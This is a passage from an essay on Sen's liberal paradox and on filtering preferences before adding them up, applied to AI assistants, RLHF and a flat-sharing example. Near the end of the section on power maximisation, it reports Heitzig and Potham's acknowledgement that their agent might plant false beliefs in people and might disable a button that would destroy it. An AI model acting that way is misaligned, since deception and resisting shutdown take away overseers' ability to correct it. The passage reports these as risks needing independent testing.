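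Sen's paradox can arise even with two copies of the book. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two choices in Sen's original example are not independent, because there is one copy and at most one of the pair can read it. Suppose a second copy makes it possible for both to read, which the prude likes least and the lewd likes most. The prude then prefers not to read and the lewd prefers to read, whatever the other does. Left to themselves, they end up with only the lewd reading, although both would prefer only the prude to read. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best individual choice leads to a result that both like less than another available one.

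The two principles can conflict even if unanimity matters only when people agree and liberty only when they disagree. D. K. Osborne argued that this division keeps them from ever meeting, but Chang relates Sen's answer that the principles apply to different pairs of options. They never rank the same pair in opposite ways, but their rankings of several pairs together are inconsistent. Mapping Ignorance describes a later extension by the philosopher Hun Chung, who proved that the conflict can still arise when people conceive of the same events differently. For example, Carl might think of his evening as watching a film, and Ben might think of it as enjoying cruelty. Some had hoped that allowing for such differences would soften the paradox.

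### Why a weighted sum sometimes overrides private choices

A sum with positive weights always meets the Pareto condition. If everyone prefers one option to another, every term is larger for the preferred option, so the total is too. The sum also can't rank options in a circle, because it gives each one a number. Sen's theorem therefore implies that the sum violates minimal liberalism for some preferences.

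Suppose both people in Sen's example assign 4 to their best option, 2 to the middle one and 0 to the worst. With equal weights, "prude reads" scores 6, "nobody reads" 4 and "lewd reads" 2. An assistant that maximizes this total therefore lends the book to the prude, who doesn't want to read it. "Lewd reads" comes last, although it is the outcome in which both people follow their own taste in books.

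No positive weights respect both people's rights. If the prude's weight is more than twice the lewd's, "nobody reads" wins, which overrides the lewd's choice to read. If the lewd's weight is more than twice the prude's, the sum respects the lewd's choice between reading and not reading, but it makes the prude read.

Adding up preferences counts against Carl's films because his flatmates' total dislike is larger than his enjoyment. This result doesn't depend on Sen's theorem, since Carl and his flatmates disagree and the unanimity condition doesn't apply. Giving Carl's preferences more weight would protect his films only until his flatmates' dislike grew enough to outweigh his enjoyment again. The theorem matters because it shows that the problem isn't limited to adding up preferences. A designer might replace the sum with a vote, or with a rule that favours whoever is worst off, but no rule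 that respects unanimity can guarantee private choices to two people whatever everyone prefers.

Asking for less liberty avoids the conflict. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses a condition called Liberalism, under which the objective follows one person's preference between two uncertain prospects when everybody else is equally well off under both. A weighted sum can meet this condition, which in that setting helps to determine how the objective should treat uncertainty. But the condition doesn't protect Carl, because Ana and Ben are not equally well off under both options. Sen (1971), in a reply also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, dismissed a similar idea from two critics, Hillinger and Lapham, as an "empty box". A liberalism that protects people's freedom only when nobody objects doesn't help anyone who needs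 protection, and it adds nothing to the Pareto condition.

### Tolerant users and Blau's test

The conflict arises only when people have particular preferences, so it may not come up. Sen noted that a single tolerant person is enough to prevent it. If one member of the group always wants other people to make their own private decisions, and wants that wish to count, then the group never unanimously prefers an illiberal outcome. This protects private decisions under a rule that overrides them only when everyone agrees, but it helps much less when the assistant adds up everyone's preferences. A fourth flatmate who thinks Carl's films are nobody else's business would save them only if that preference were stronger than 1 unit.

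Relying on tolerance also makes privacy insecure. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* examines the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which people are free only if they are not subject to anyone else's arbitrary power. The paper argues that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and leads to the same paradox, and it casts doubt on the standard escapes that restrict preferences. In the flat, if Carl can watch his films only because his flatmates happen not to mind, he is still subject to their power.

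In 1975, Julian Blau proposed testing instead whether people care more about somebody else's affairs than about their own, using only their rankings. The prude's preference about his own reading covers one step, from "nobody reads" down to "prude reads". His preference about the lewd's reading covers both that step and the next, down to "lewd reads", so it must be stronger. It also opposes what the lewd wants, which makes the prude meddlesome in Blau's sense. By the same reasoning, the lewd is meddlesome too.

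When two people each decide a different private matter, Sen's conflict can arise only if both are meddlesome. This follows from the general proof, in which each person has to rank their own two options between the other person's two. A designer could therefore guarantee private choices except when both people meddle, and let unanimity prevail when they do. That seems harsh on the prude, because even if he has no business controlling the lewd's reading, it is odd that he should lose control of his own.

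Blau's test also misses mild disapproval. Suppose Ana and Ben each give 3 units of weight to what they themselves read in bed and only 2 to Carl's films. Neither is meddlesome in Blau's sense, so Carl keeps his films under a rule that suspends private rights only for meddlers. But a designer who still summed preferences, and used the test only to decide which ones to delete, would delete none, and Carl's 3 units would lose to Ana and Ben's combined 4, as before.

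### Waiving and trading rights

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed keeping the Pareto condition but letting a right lapse when insisting on it would leave its owner worse off. The prude has a right to choose "nobody reads" over "prude reads". But if he insists on it, the lewd can use his own right to move from "nobody reads" to "lewd reads", which the prude likes least. The prude therefore does better to waive his right and read the book.

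Sen objected that under this system personal rights always give way to the unanimous preference, which rests on what people want for others. Chang replies that the system puts the prude's meddling ahead of his own comfort only because the prude does so himself. This is a good answer if the prude really chooses to waive his right, but Gibbard's rule derives the waiver from people's rankings. For an assistant, inferring from the prude's browsing that he would accept the deal, and then putting the novel on his reading list, is quite different from asking him.

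We could instead let the two make a contract in which the prude promises to read the book and the lewd promises not to. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought Sen "transparently wrong" to call this outcome illiberal, since the right to make contracts is among the most important liberal rights. Brian Barry similarly held that liberalism protects people's private sphere from unwanted interference but doesn't prevent them from trading parts of it. Guaranteeing that each person follows their own taste in books would require forbidding a bargain they both want.

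Sen doubted that the bargain would work, because once the lewd has handed over the book, he can't be sure that the prude is reading it. Other economists found related problems. For example, people can manipulate Gibbard's system by cheating, and they may find it hard to know when to waive a right. Chang calls these practical obstacles, which don't show that the trade would be bad if it happened, and Sen agrees. But they matter more to the designer of an assistant than to a philosopher, because an assistant might well be able to enforce the deal. It could check how long the prude spends on each page, though this would surely be a worse intrusion than anything in Sen's example.

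Sen also questioned whether the two would want to trade, since people often think they should mind their own business. Chang answers that if either refuses on principle, they don't both prefer the trade, all things considered, so refusing it doesn't violate the Pareto condition. Sen resists this by defining utility as happiness or satisfied desire instead of whatever a person would choose, so the two might both be happier after a trade that one of them turns down. The paradox survives on that definition, but it is less worrying, because there is little reason to impose a benefit on people who have considered and refused it.

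If the decision about the films belongs to Carl and the flatmates can trade, Ana and Ben have to persuade him to give the films up. They could each take over some of his chores, which would make each of them 1.75 units worse off and Carl 3.5 units better off. Overall, Carl would be 0.5 better off than if he had kept the films, and Ana and Ben would each be 0.25 better off. Carl gives up the films, as he would under the sum, but he gets something in return and could have refused. Enforcement is again a problem, because Ana and Ben can't tell what he watches in private unless the assistant reports it to them. People who trade away one private decision shouldn't have to give up the rest of their privacy to prove they are keeping the deal. Carl might also develop a taste for horror films because he has noticed that his flatmates will do his chores if he stops watching them.

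### Discounting some preferences

Sen would sometimes give up the Pareto condition, because he distinguished having a preference from wanting it to count. The lewd may not be able to help enjoying the thought of the prude's embarrassment, but still agree that this is no reason to make the prude read anything. Sen's "conditional" Pareto principle requires the rule to follow a unanimous preference only when people want the preferences behind it to count. If the lewd withdraws his wish about the prude's reading, the unanimity disappears, and each can read what he likes.

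It is harder to know what to do if nobody withdraws any of their preferences. Sen allowed that an outsider might judge that some parts of people's preferences should not count, but the outsider would then be overruling something everyone involved prefers. Ignoring parts of preferences in this way has the same difficulties as any other filter on preferences. The case for it is that a desire's strength doesn't settle its importance. Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who would rather not read a certain book, but feels more strongly that Ms B should not read it. His weaker desire may still matter more morally, because he has a right to decide what he reads, whereas what Ms B reads is her decision.

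The economist James Mirrlees, in the same volume, accepted part of this. He would ignore A's unhappiness about B's reading where A "could just decide not to be unhappy". This test might be useful for trivial annoyances, but people can seldom decide not to be upset by what they think is wrong. If Ben really lies awake over Carl's films, the assistant could treat his distress as a reason to help him but not to stop Carl, as it would with a spiteful flatmate's distress.

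### Rights as limits on the collective decision

The philosopher Robert Nozick removed private decisions from the collective ranking. In his view, people exercise their rights as they choose, which fixes certain features of the world, and a collective ranking may then guide the choice among the remaining options. The lewd reads the book and the prude doesn't, even if another arrangement would have ranked higher. This avoids the circle because rights limit the options instead of ranking them.

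An assistant built on this model would have a list of matters for each user to decide, and would maximise its sum only over the rest. Carl's films would be on his list, so the assistant would never count his flatmates' feelings about them. This leaves the sum of all-in utility 1 unit lower than if he stopped watching them, but the three of them can recover that unit if Carl agrees to the chores. Nozick's limits allow such trades, because giving up a right by agreement is one way of exercising it. But when people can't make or enforce an agreement, the limits can leave everyone with an outcome they all like less than another.

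Somebody also has to decide which matters count as private. A film Carl watches in his room is private until it slows down the connection during Ana's video call, which the assistant could treat as an ordinary conflict over bandwidth. The colour of his walls is private, but perhaps not if the landlord will charge all three of them for repainting. Sen's theorem can't settle such cases because it assumes we already know which matters are private. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a paper in economic theory, makes the related point that minimal liberalism is sensible for things like wallpaper but not for public policy. Applied to state surveillance, minimal liberalism would require at least two people to have dictatorial power over some part of what the state does.

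Such limits also leave much of the sum unchanged. The kitchen and the soundproofing compete for shared money, so neither is Carl's alone to decide, and he can still lose sleep because Ana and Ben are friends. A right to private choices protects people from meddling but doesn't ensure them a fair share of what the group owns together.

### What the theorem implies for AI alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for adjusting a language model after its initial training. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Mishra treats the people who give feedback as voters and concludes that no democratic version of RLHF can respect every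 user's private preferences, and that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Mishra also concludes that developers should align models narrowly with particular groups.

The theorem is correct, but the paper's example doesn't illustrate it. Two people consider three statements about a political party: (1) that it is fascist, (2) that it is not, and (3) that its agenda is too complicated for either label. Mishra gives A the ranking 3, 1, 2 and B the ranking 2, 3, 1. B decides between 2 and 3, which puts 2 above 3. The paper also says B should decide between 1 and 3, but the reason given, that A should not be forced to reveal a political bias, suggests that Mishra meant A. Either way, 3 ranks above 1, because both people prefer it. They agree on no other pair, so the overall ranking is 2, 3, 1, which is consistent. To produce Sen's cycle, A would have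 to decide between 1 and 3, and B would need the ranking 1, 2, 3. But B is supposed to reject the claim that the party is fascist, so B is unlikely to rank it first.

Correcting the rankings would leave a more serious problem. If a model gives everyone the same answer about a political party, that answer isn't a private matter for any of the people who trained it. Letting one of them decide what all users read would be closer to dictatorship than to liberty, so minimal liberalism is not a reasonable demand here.

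In Mishra's other, better example, a student using a chatbot in class doesn't want to encounter language that the student considers racist. What appears in the student's own conversation may well be a private matter, but if so, the system can give different users different answers. Sen's conflict then arises only if people also have strong enough preferences about what others see. The theorem shows that no rule can respect both private choices and unanimity for every possible set of preferences, but not that a violation will occur for the preferences users actually have, or that every user will suffer one.

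The advice to align models with narrower groups doesn't follow either, because the paradox arises even in a group of two, the prude and the lewd. A smaller group might be easier to serve if its members were more alike or more tolerant, but that would be due to their preferences rather than the group's size.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) gives another reason for caution by identifying differences between social choice and RLHF that affect how classic theorems carry over. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) credits Mishra with applying a different result, Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rules, to RLHF. Sen's theorem assumes the Pareto condition, which a trained reward model may not meet.

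Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why. If a reward model could score each answer independently, the usual training method would rank answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, and this ranking respects unanimity. But practical reward models compute all their scores from the same parameters, so raising one answer's score changes others. They present a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a model trained to score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can lower-rank an answer that every annotator prefers to the alternative. This can happen when the features that separate the two answers have little influence on how well the model fits the other comparisons. Such a system escapes Sen's dilemma only in the sense that it doesn't reliably respect unanimity, which doesn't give anyone more privacy.

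RLHF can override private choices for a simpler reason, much as the sum did with Carl's films. Annotators usually compare answers that other people will receive, so their judgments are largely external preferences unless they are told to judge on the user's behalf. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons doesn't record whose private choice each answer concerns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that when the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the result reflects an unstated aggregation rule rather than society's preference.

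*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses Sen's theorem only as an analogy. It is about explaining a machine-learning model by ranking its input features by importance. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them differently, and the paper compares letting each model determine the ranking to giving a person one of Sen's individual rights. The comparison is fairly loose. Sen gives people rights over different private matters, and the conflict appears only when unanimous preferences must also be respected. Models that rank the same features differently conflict directly, like two people who both have the right to choose the colour of one wall.

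Personalisation is the nearest thing in current alignment research to giving users their own private sphere. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a separate reward function for each user from a handful of comparisons, by assuming that users differ in only a few respects. The student in Mishra's example could then have a chatbot that avoids certain language without changing anybody else's. Some researchers want to limit personalisation because it may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Insofar as they are worried about the user's own good, they have a well-meant preference about somebody else's reading, like Ana's about Carl's films. If they worry instead that citizens who never see the same information will find it difficult to govern themselves together, their objection is harder to dismiss as meddling.

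## Ways of filtering preferences before they are added

Since a list of private matters can't protect Carl's sleep, a designer could keep the same options but change the preferences before the assistant adds them up. Philosophers call this filtering or laundering preferences.

### What goes in and what comes out

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, distinguishes two ways to stop nasty preferences from producing nasty decisions. An output filter rules out certain options however much utility they would bring, as most rights do. An input filter excludes certain desires before utilities are added up. Goodin thinks that critics of utilitarianism turn to rights too soon, and should first see whether they can filter out the nasty preferences.

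He has two objections to relying on rights alone. First, rights need a boundary around private life, and the usual way of drawing it is circular. Almost everything a person does affects somebody else, so Mill defined private acts as those that don't interfere with the interests other people ought to have as rights. But then we can't use private acts to justify the rights. Second, if a state counts its citizens' contempt for a minority and a constitutional right then blocks the result, the state has already insulted the minority by treating contempt as a reason.

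The point about respect fits a parliament better than a household program, since Carl may never find out that the assistant stores a weight of −0.5 for Ben's feelings about him. A more useful point, which Goodin makes in a footnote, is that output filters still let people's hostile wishes affect the choice among the remaining options. A rule against breaking Carl's headphones doesn't stop Ben's grudge from counting in favour of the kitchen. If the designer banned every option that a grudge might favour, nobody could ask for a new kitchen.

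Goodin first published the argument in 1986 and found few if any input filters in use. He proposed extending the courtesies of parliamentary debate, which stop members from insulting each other, to cover insults to groups of citizens. He admits that this would be little more than a polite fiction, because members could still vote as their prejudiced constituents wished. An assistant that stores caring weights as numbers can go further and change the numbers, if it can estimate them.

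Goodin also looks for reasons to filter that would satisfy someone who cares only about giving people what they want. Applied to Ben, they are roughly as follows. Ben's behaviour may misrepresent his preferences because he is missing some facts. He may agree to have his grudges ignored if everyone else does the same. He may wish he didn't resent Carl, in which case ignoring the resentment respects one of his own preferences. His other preferences may imply that he should want the grudge ignored, even if he would never admit it. Goodin borrows the example of a driver who knows the risks but won't wear a seat belt, although he needs his health for everything else he plans to do. The last reason, from Harsanyi, is that we add up preferences out of goodwill in the first place.

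These reasons cover only some grudges. Ben may know all the facts and be content to resent Carl. He gains nothing from a truce with Carl, who has no grudge to give up. The argument from implied preferences is ingenious but strained when Goodin applies it to sadists. A sadist, he says, enjoys kicking a man more than a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so the sadist needs public policy to respect that dignity. But the sadist could be glad that everyone else respects his victim and still want an exception for himself. Goodin accepts that we may want to filter more than people's own preferences can justify, and that we would then have to appeal to ideals.

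### Deleting all external preferences, or only hostile ones

The most thorough filter deletes all external preferences. The assistant sets every caring weight for another person to zero and drops any term for what other people do in private. It also resets each user's weight for their own well-being to 1, because envy and pride can inflate that weight. It then adds up the users' personal well-being. Chang cites the philosopher Jean Hampton, who suggested that the parties to an ideal social contract should likewise consider only their own concerns, because otherwise the contract would be skewed against people they hated and in favour of people they loved.

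A narrower filter removes only hostile preferences, by setting negative caring weights to zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. The economist Peter Hammond proposed something close to this. He would count self-interested preferences and "good" ones, using ethical criteria to decide which are good.

In the flat, with Ana and Ben's friendship and Ben's grudge both present, the two filters choose different plans.

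| Filter | Effective weights (Ana, Ben, Carl) | Plan P (kitchen) | Plan Q (soundproofing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 12 | 5 |
| Hostile preferences deleted | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 12 | 10 |
| All external preferences deleted | 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 10 |

Deleting Ben's spite doubles Carl's effective weight, but only to two-thirds of everyone else's. Carl gets his soundproofing only if it is worth more than 24 units to him with no filter, more than 12 with spite deleted, and more than 8 with all external preferences deleted. A designer who removes only the ugliest preferences may therefore think the problem is solved even though Carl still has no soundproofing and is losing sleep.

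The narrower filter also lets through well-meant meddling, such as Ana's disapproval of Carl's horror films. An even narrower filter, which Chang attributes to the legal scholar Edwin Baker, would exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth. It would exclude the preferences of Dworkin's Nazi, but probably not Ben's, since Ben can resent Carl over a deposit without thinking him inferior.

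### What Ben would want if he knew more

Another filter replaces people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they were well informed and thought carefully. Proponents hope spite would then disappear by itself.

Harsanyi suggests two ways to estimate informed preferences. One is to infer from a person's other preferences what they would choose if they knew a fact they lack. The other is to look at what knowledgeable people generally want, adjusting for anything unusual about the person. Both work well for a patient with pneumonia who asks for the wrong drug, because the patient presumably wants whichever drug cures pneumonia. They help less with a grudge, because well-informed people differ in how they feel about someone who has wronged them.

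The result for the flat depends on the facts and on how the flatmates would react to them. If Ana and Ben's feelings for each other stay the same, plan P scores 12 and plan Q scores 10 times Carl's effective weight, so Q scores higher when that weight is above 1.2.

| What Ana and Ben would feel if informed | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ben learns that the landlord kept the deposit, and stops resenting Carl | 12 | 10 |
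| Ben knows all the facts and still resents Carl | 12 | 5 |
| Ben stops resenting Carl, and both realise how badly he sleeps and care about him with a weight of 0.25 | 12 | 15 |
| Ana learns that Carl cheated Ben, and resents him as much as Ben does | 12 | 0 |

In the last row, better information leaves Carl worse off than he was with no filter.

People may disagree even about settled facts. Harsanyi notes that each observer has to define someone else's informed preferences using the best information that observer has, so two observers may define them differently. By the same reasoning, people who define their own informed preferences will arrive at their actual preferences. If the assistant asks Ben what he would want if he were well informed, he will presumably think he already is and describe what he wants now.

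The answer also depends on what "informed" means. The philosopher Richard Brandt considers a desire rational if it survives a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying the desire. Harsanyi objects that an addict's craving might survive this even though the addict, after careful thought, would much rather be rid of it. Ben's resentment could survive Brandt's procedure but fail Harsanyi's test if Ben decided on reflection that he would be better off without it.

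Harsanyi also does not count every preference a person might acquire. The philosopher James Griffin gave the example of a man who dislikes caviar but would love it after training his palate. Harsanyi answers that the man's informed preference is for caviar with a trained palate, so there is no point in serving it to him now. Similarly, Ben might grow fond of Carl after a month of shared dinners, but more information alone would not make him fond of Carl today.

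Correcting mistakes is still worthwhile. If the assistant knows that the landlord kept the deposit, it can tell Ben, which is simpler than guessing how he would feel if he knew. But information is a poor substitute for the other filters, and Harsanyi used it alongside them.

### Maximising power instead

A designer could also stop using preferences altogether and measure happiness instead, as Ng would. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose another alternative, an AI agent that tries to increase people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. The agent neither knows nor forms beliefs about their actual goals, which Heitzig and Potham consider changeable and impossible to identify with certainty.

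For each person, the robot considers a wide range of possible goals. Each goal is an event, such as being in a certain place, and the robot estimates the probability V that the person would bring it about if they tried. The estimate allows for mistakes, habits and limited knowledge of what others will do. It then calculates

X = V₁² + V₂² + … + Vₖ²

and takes the person's power to be log₂ X, measured in bits. (The exponent is adjustable, and 2 is the value in their experiment.) Someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has an X of 2 and a power of 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, has an X of 4 × (½)² = 1 and a power of zero. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards reliable choices.

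To combine several people's power at a given moment, the robot adds up 1/X for each person and favours the situation with the smallest total, at the setting Heitzig and Potham recommend. This gives priority to people with few options. Suppose Carl is so tired that he can do only two things with his day. Soundproofing (plan Q) would give him four options, while the kitchen (plan P) would take Ana and Ben from eight options each to 16. The total is 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.625 for P and 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.5 for Q, so the robot favours Q. If Carl also had eight options and soundproofing gave him 16, the totals would be 0.25 for P and 0.3125 for Q, and the robot would favour P. Neither result depends on anyone's friendships or grudges, or on how much anyone would enjoy the kitchen or the sleep.

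Heitzig and Potham chose this setting partly to protect a person's last choice. Taking that choice away reduces X from 2 to 1 and adds ½ to the total, and no gain to one other person who already has a choice can make up for that. Gains to several people can, for example if three others each go from two options to four, which lowers the total by ¾. A large enough majority can therefore outweigh a minority, but only if the majority gains options and not just satisfaction.

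In a small simulation, a locked door stood between a human and their goal. The robot wasn't told the goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The simulation had only one human, so it didn't test how the robot balances one person's power against another's.

The distinction between personal and external preferences also arises in this proposal, when the designer chooses the possible goals. A possible goal can be any event, including "Carl is awake at noon." If the designer includes that event among Ben's possible goals, control over Carl's sleep becomes part of Ben's power, and the robot must weigh it against Carl's power to sleep. This problem didn't come up in the simulation because all the goals were places where the human could stand. To avoid it in a shared flat, the designer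 has to decide which events should count among Ben's possible goals.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals, and that it might disable a button that would destroy it, since a destroyed robot can't help anyone. They suggest penalties to reduce some of these side effects and call for independent testing.

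### Chang's filter and the case for counting everything

Chang's liberal theory of social welfare is the most fully worked-out filter. It excludes external preferences but keeps personal ones that rest on moral views. Everyone is entitled to the outcome that is best by personal preferences alone, but they can jointly give up this entitlement if they all prefer another outcome when all their preferences are counted.

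Chang illustrates this with Sen's prude and lewd, who now also have some money to divide. Both get the same enjoyment from any given amount, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so their personal preferences favour an equal split with only the lewd reading the book. Both would prefer that only the prude read it, and Chang's theory allows this. If the lewd also wanted the prude to be poorer out of malice, an ordinary sum of utilities would shift money from the prude to the lewd. Chang's theory would keep the equal split, because the prude doesn't agree to give it up.

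The filter makes an exception when everyone gains. Its purpose is to stop people from having to make sacrifices for other people's external preferences, and nobody makes such a sacrifice in that case.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, reject filters along with every other principle that gives weight to anything besides people's well-being. They count the satisfaction of all preferences, even objectionable ones, as part of well-being. Their main argument, which has four steps, is that any such principle will sometimes make everyone worse off.

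1. Take two sets of legal rules, Fair and Unfair, under which each person is equally well off. If fairness has any weight of its own, Fair must be better in at least one such case.
2. Change Unfair so that it saves a tiny amount in administrative costs, perhaps a penny per person, and share out the savings equally.
3. If fairness has any real weight, a penny each can't outweigh it, so Fair is still better.
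4. But everyone is now worse off under Fair, by a penny.

They also consider cases where everyone is in the same position, such as drivers who are all equally likely to injure someone or be injured. If a rule chosen for its fairness lowers total well-being in such a case, it lowers everyone's well-being by the same amount.

Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, answers both arguments by saying that everyone would agree to waive the fair outcome. This requires rejecting the third step, because a gain of a penny each is then enough to outweigh any amount of unfairness. Kaplow and Shavell object that fairness would have almost no weight if a billionth of a cent could override it. Chang replies that this can happen only when everyone gains, and that if even one person loses, fairness takes priority over any gain in total well-being.

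Chang's theory also lets the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available, which Kaplow and Shavell regard as inconsistent. But this seems reasonable when people can waive their rights, because whether people accept a deal normally depends on what will happen if they refuse. The prude agrees to read the book only because the lewd would otherwise read it. If the lewd couldn't get a copy, the prude would have no reason to give up his right not to read it.

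The dispute continued in the *Journal of Political Economy*, where Chang, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden argued that Kaplow and Shavell's result needed strong assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied in *Any Non-Welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that this was irrelevant to their main point, because their critics conceded that a conflict could still arise in any particular society.

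Chang has the stronger argument in Carl's case. Ana and Ben prefer the kitchen and Carl prefers the soundproofing, so no plan in the example is better for everyone than another. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is about unanimous preferences, so it can't show that the assistant should count Ben's grudge when doing so leaves Carl worse off. It is a stronger objection to a filter that allows no exceptions.

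They do leave a designer one response to objectionable preferences, which is to give less weight to the people who have them. Their framework formally allows this, although they say it goes against the spirit of some of their arguments. In the flat, this would be a clumsy remedy. With every preference still included, the assistant would choose Q only if it cut Ben's weight from 1 to below 4/11, or about 0.36. Ben's own dinners would then count for about a third as much as Ana's because of his grudge against Carl. A filter would remove the grudge and keep his other preferences at full weight.

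### Whose morality?

One objection to filtering is that it brings in the designer's morality. People use an assistant to get what they want, and may not want a software company to decide which of their wishes are acceptable.

Chang borrows a reply from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, that someone can refuse to count a preference without telling its owner what is good for them. On this view, Ben may be better off if Carl sleeps badly, but other people have no obligation to make that happen. Harsanyi makes a similar distinction when he says that he has no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, though he has no right to forcibly stop him from drinking. The assistant can likewise decline to act on Ben's grudge without trying to change how he feels.

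This is still a moral judgement, as Scanlon says. But counting the grudge is a moral judgement too, and a designer who adds up all preferences has made it on Carl's behalf. Some filters also require more judgement than others. A designer who deletes hostile preferences must decide whether Ben is malicious or has a fair complaint, but one who deletes all external preferences only has to decide whom his wish is about. The broader rule may therefore involve less moralising about users' motives, even though it removes more of their preferences.

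The users could also choose the filter themselves, through the mutual agreement that Goodin describes. He points out that some minorities are so weak that the majority will never need the same restraint from them, so the majority has to accept the arrangement on principle. Ana and Ben are such a majority. They stand to lose a kitchen, and Carl has no feelings about them that they need to exclude from the sum. They might be more willing to agree on the day they all move in, before anyone knows who will become friends.

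### Children, animals and strangers

A filter that deletes external preferences can also harm people and animals who don't use the assistant. If Ben's well-being is already in the sum, it counts whether or not Ana cares about him. But the well-being of a child, a neighbour's cat or a worker in a distant factory may count only because a user cares about them.

Suppose a cheap rat poison would save each of three flatmates 1 unit but harm the cat next door by 10. Only Ana cares about the cat, with a weight of 0.5. If the assistant counts her concern, the poison scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the assistant doesn't buy it. If it deletes all external preferences, the poison scores 3 and the assistant buys it. Deleting only hostile preferences gives the better result here, because it keeps Ana's concern.

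The natural reply is to include the cat's own well-being in the sum. The poison then scores 3 − 10 = −7, whether or not Ana likes cats. This is surely a better basis for the cat's safety than one flatmate's affection, but somebody must decide who counts and how to compare a cat's well-being with a person's. Heitzig and Potham expect any approach to alignment to have trouble deciding who counts as human. Also, if the sum gave full weight to every stranger the assistant could help, the assistant would give the flat's grocery budget to charity.

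A compromise is to delete preferences about other users but keep goodwill towards outsiders. This protects the neighbours' cat as long as somebody in the flat likes it. If nobody does, the assistant would still need an output filter, such as a rule against poisoning the neighbours' animals. Goodin allows for such rules as a backup in case something gets past the filter on preferences.

Parents' concern for their children is less of a problem for the filter than it may seem, because parents can still spend their own share of the budget on a child. The filter only stops this concern from adding weight to the parents' claim on what the users share. If the child lives in the flat, the assistant can count the child's well-being directly, even if the child is too young to give it instructions.

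### Considered convictions

The last objection is that a filter excludes the views people hold most seriously. Someone may have thought for years about how a community should treat its members, and the assistant would discard their conclusions while still counting minor personal preferences, such as which biscuits they like.

Goodin argues that when people decide things together, they already filter their own preferences in the opposite direction, suppressing the selfish ones and expressing those that concern the common good. Anthropologists in Thailand found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because values about the community became more important during the discussion. American voters seem to reward politicians more for improvements in the national economy than for improvements in their own finances. This explanation of the voting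 studies is Goodin's own, not the researchers', and some people may voice public-spirited reasons only because selfish ones would embarrass them. But if he is right, a filter that keeps only personal preferences discards the ones that people themselves consider appropriate to a joint decision.

Chang's filter still counts convictions about one's own life and leaves out only those about how others should live. Leaving out Ben's view that nobody should enjoy horror films seems right, because Carl's enjoyment is already in the sum and Ben's conviction doesn't reveal any interest that the assistant has left out.

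Other convictions draw attention to missing interests. Goodin mentions that the risk of dying gives an individual a reason to care less about later benefits. By mid-century life tables, this risk justified discounting them by about 0.4% a year for a 40-year-old American and 2.15% for an Indian of the same age. Yet as citizens, the same people will vote for projects that bring few benefits until long after they are dead. If a town's assistant counted only residents' personal preferences, it would plant too few slow-growing trees. Residents who want more trees are speaking for people who will live there later, so the assistant can safely ignore that preference only if it counts those people in some other way.

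## Whether a filtered sum still respects unanimous agreement

If every resident of the town wants more slow-growing trees but the assistant filters out that wish, it may refuse to plant them even though nobody agrees with the refusal.

Harsanyi derived the weighted sum by requiring the objective to prefer whatever everyone prefers, which is the Pareto condition. A designer who adopts the sum for this reason and then removes some of the preferences can end up with an objective that violates the condition that justified it. Chang points out that Sen's example of the prude and the lewd shows this. If only personal preferences count, the best outcome is for the lewd to read the book, although both would rather the prude read it.

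### A toy that everybody wants

Hänni gives a simpler example in *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*. Two parents are thinking of buying their child an expensive toy and splitting the cost. The toy would raise the child's well-being by 10 units, and paying for it would lower each parent's by 9. Each parent cares about the child as much as about themselves, but the parents don't care about each other, and the child cares only about itself.

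| | First parent | Second parent | Child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in personal well-being | −9 | −9 | +10 | −8 |
| Change in all-in utility | +1 | +1 | +10 | +12 |

All three want the toy, so an assistant that adds up all-in utility buys it, but one that adds up personal well-being refuses because the family's total would fall by 8 units.

Each parent weighs the child's 10 units against their own loss of 9 and ignores the other parent's loss, so the same 10 units justify two sacrifices but can only make up for one. If the parents had a caring weight for each other of more than one ninth, neither would want the toy, so the problem is partly that they care too little about each other. It can arise even when the child isn't selfish. Suppose each parent loses 5, the child gains 9, and the child and each parent have a caring weight of 0.8 for one another. Counting how much they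 care, each parent gains 2.2 and the child gains 1, but total well-being still falls by 1.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, describe a strong form of the Pareto condition as a requirement of benevolence. But benevolence could mean wanting the family's lives to go well, in which case the assistant should keep the money, or wanting to give them what they ask for, in which case it should buy the toy. The Pareto condition seems obvious mainly because these two aims rarely conflict when everybody agrees.

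### When agreement does raise total well-being

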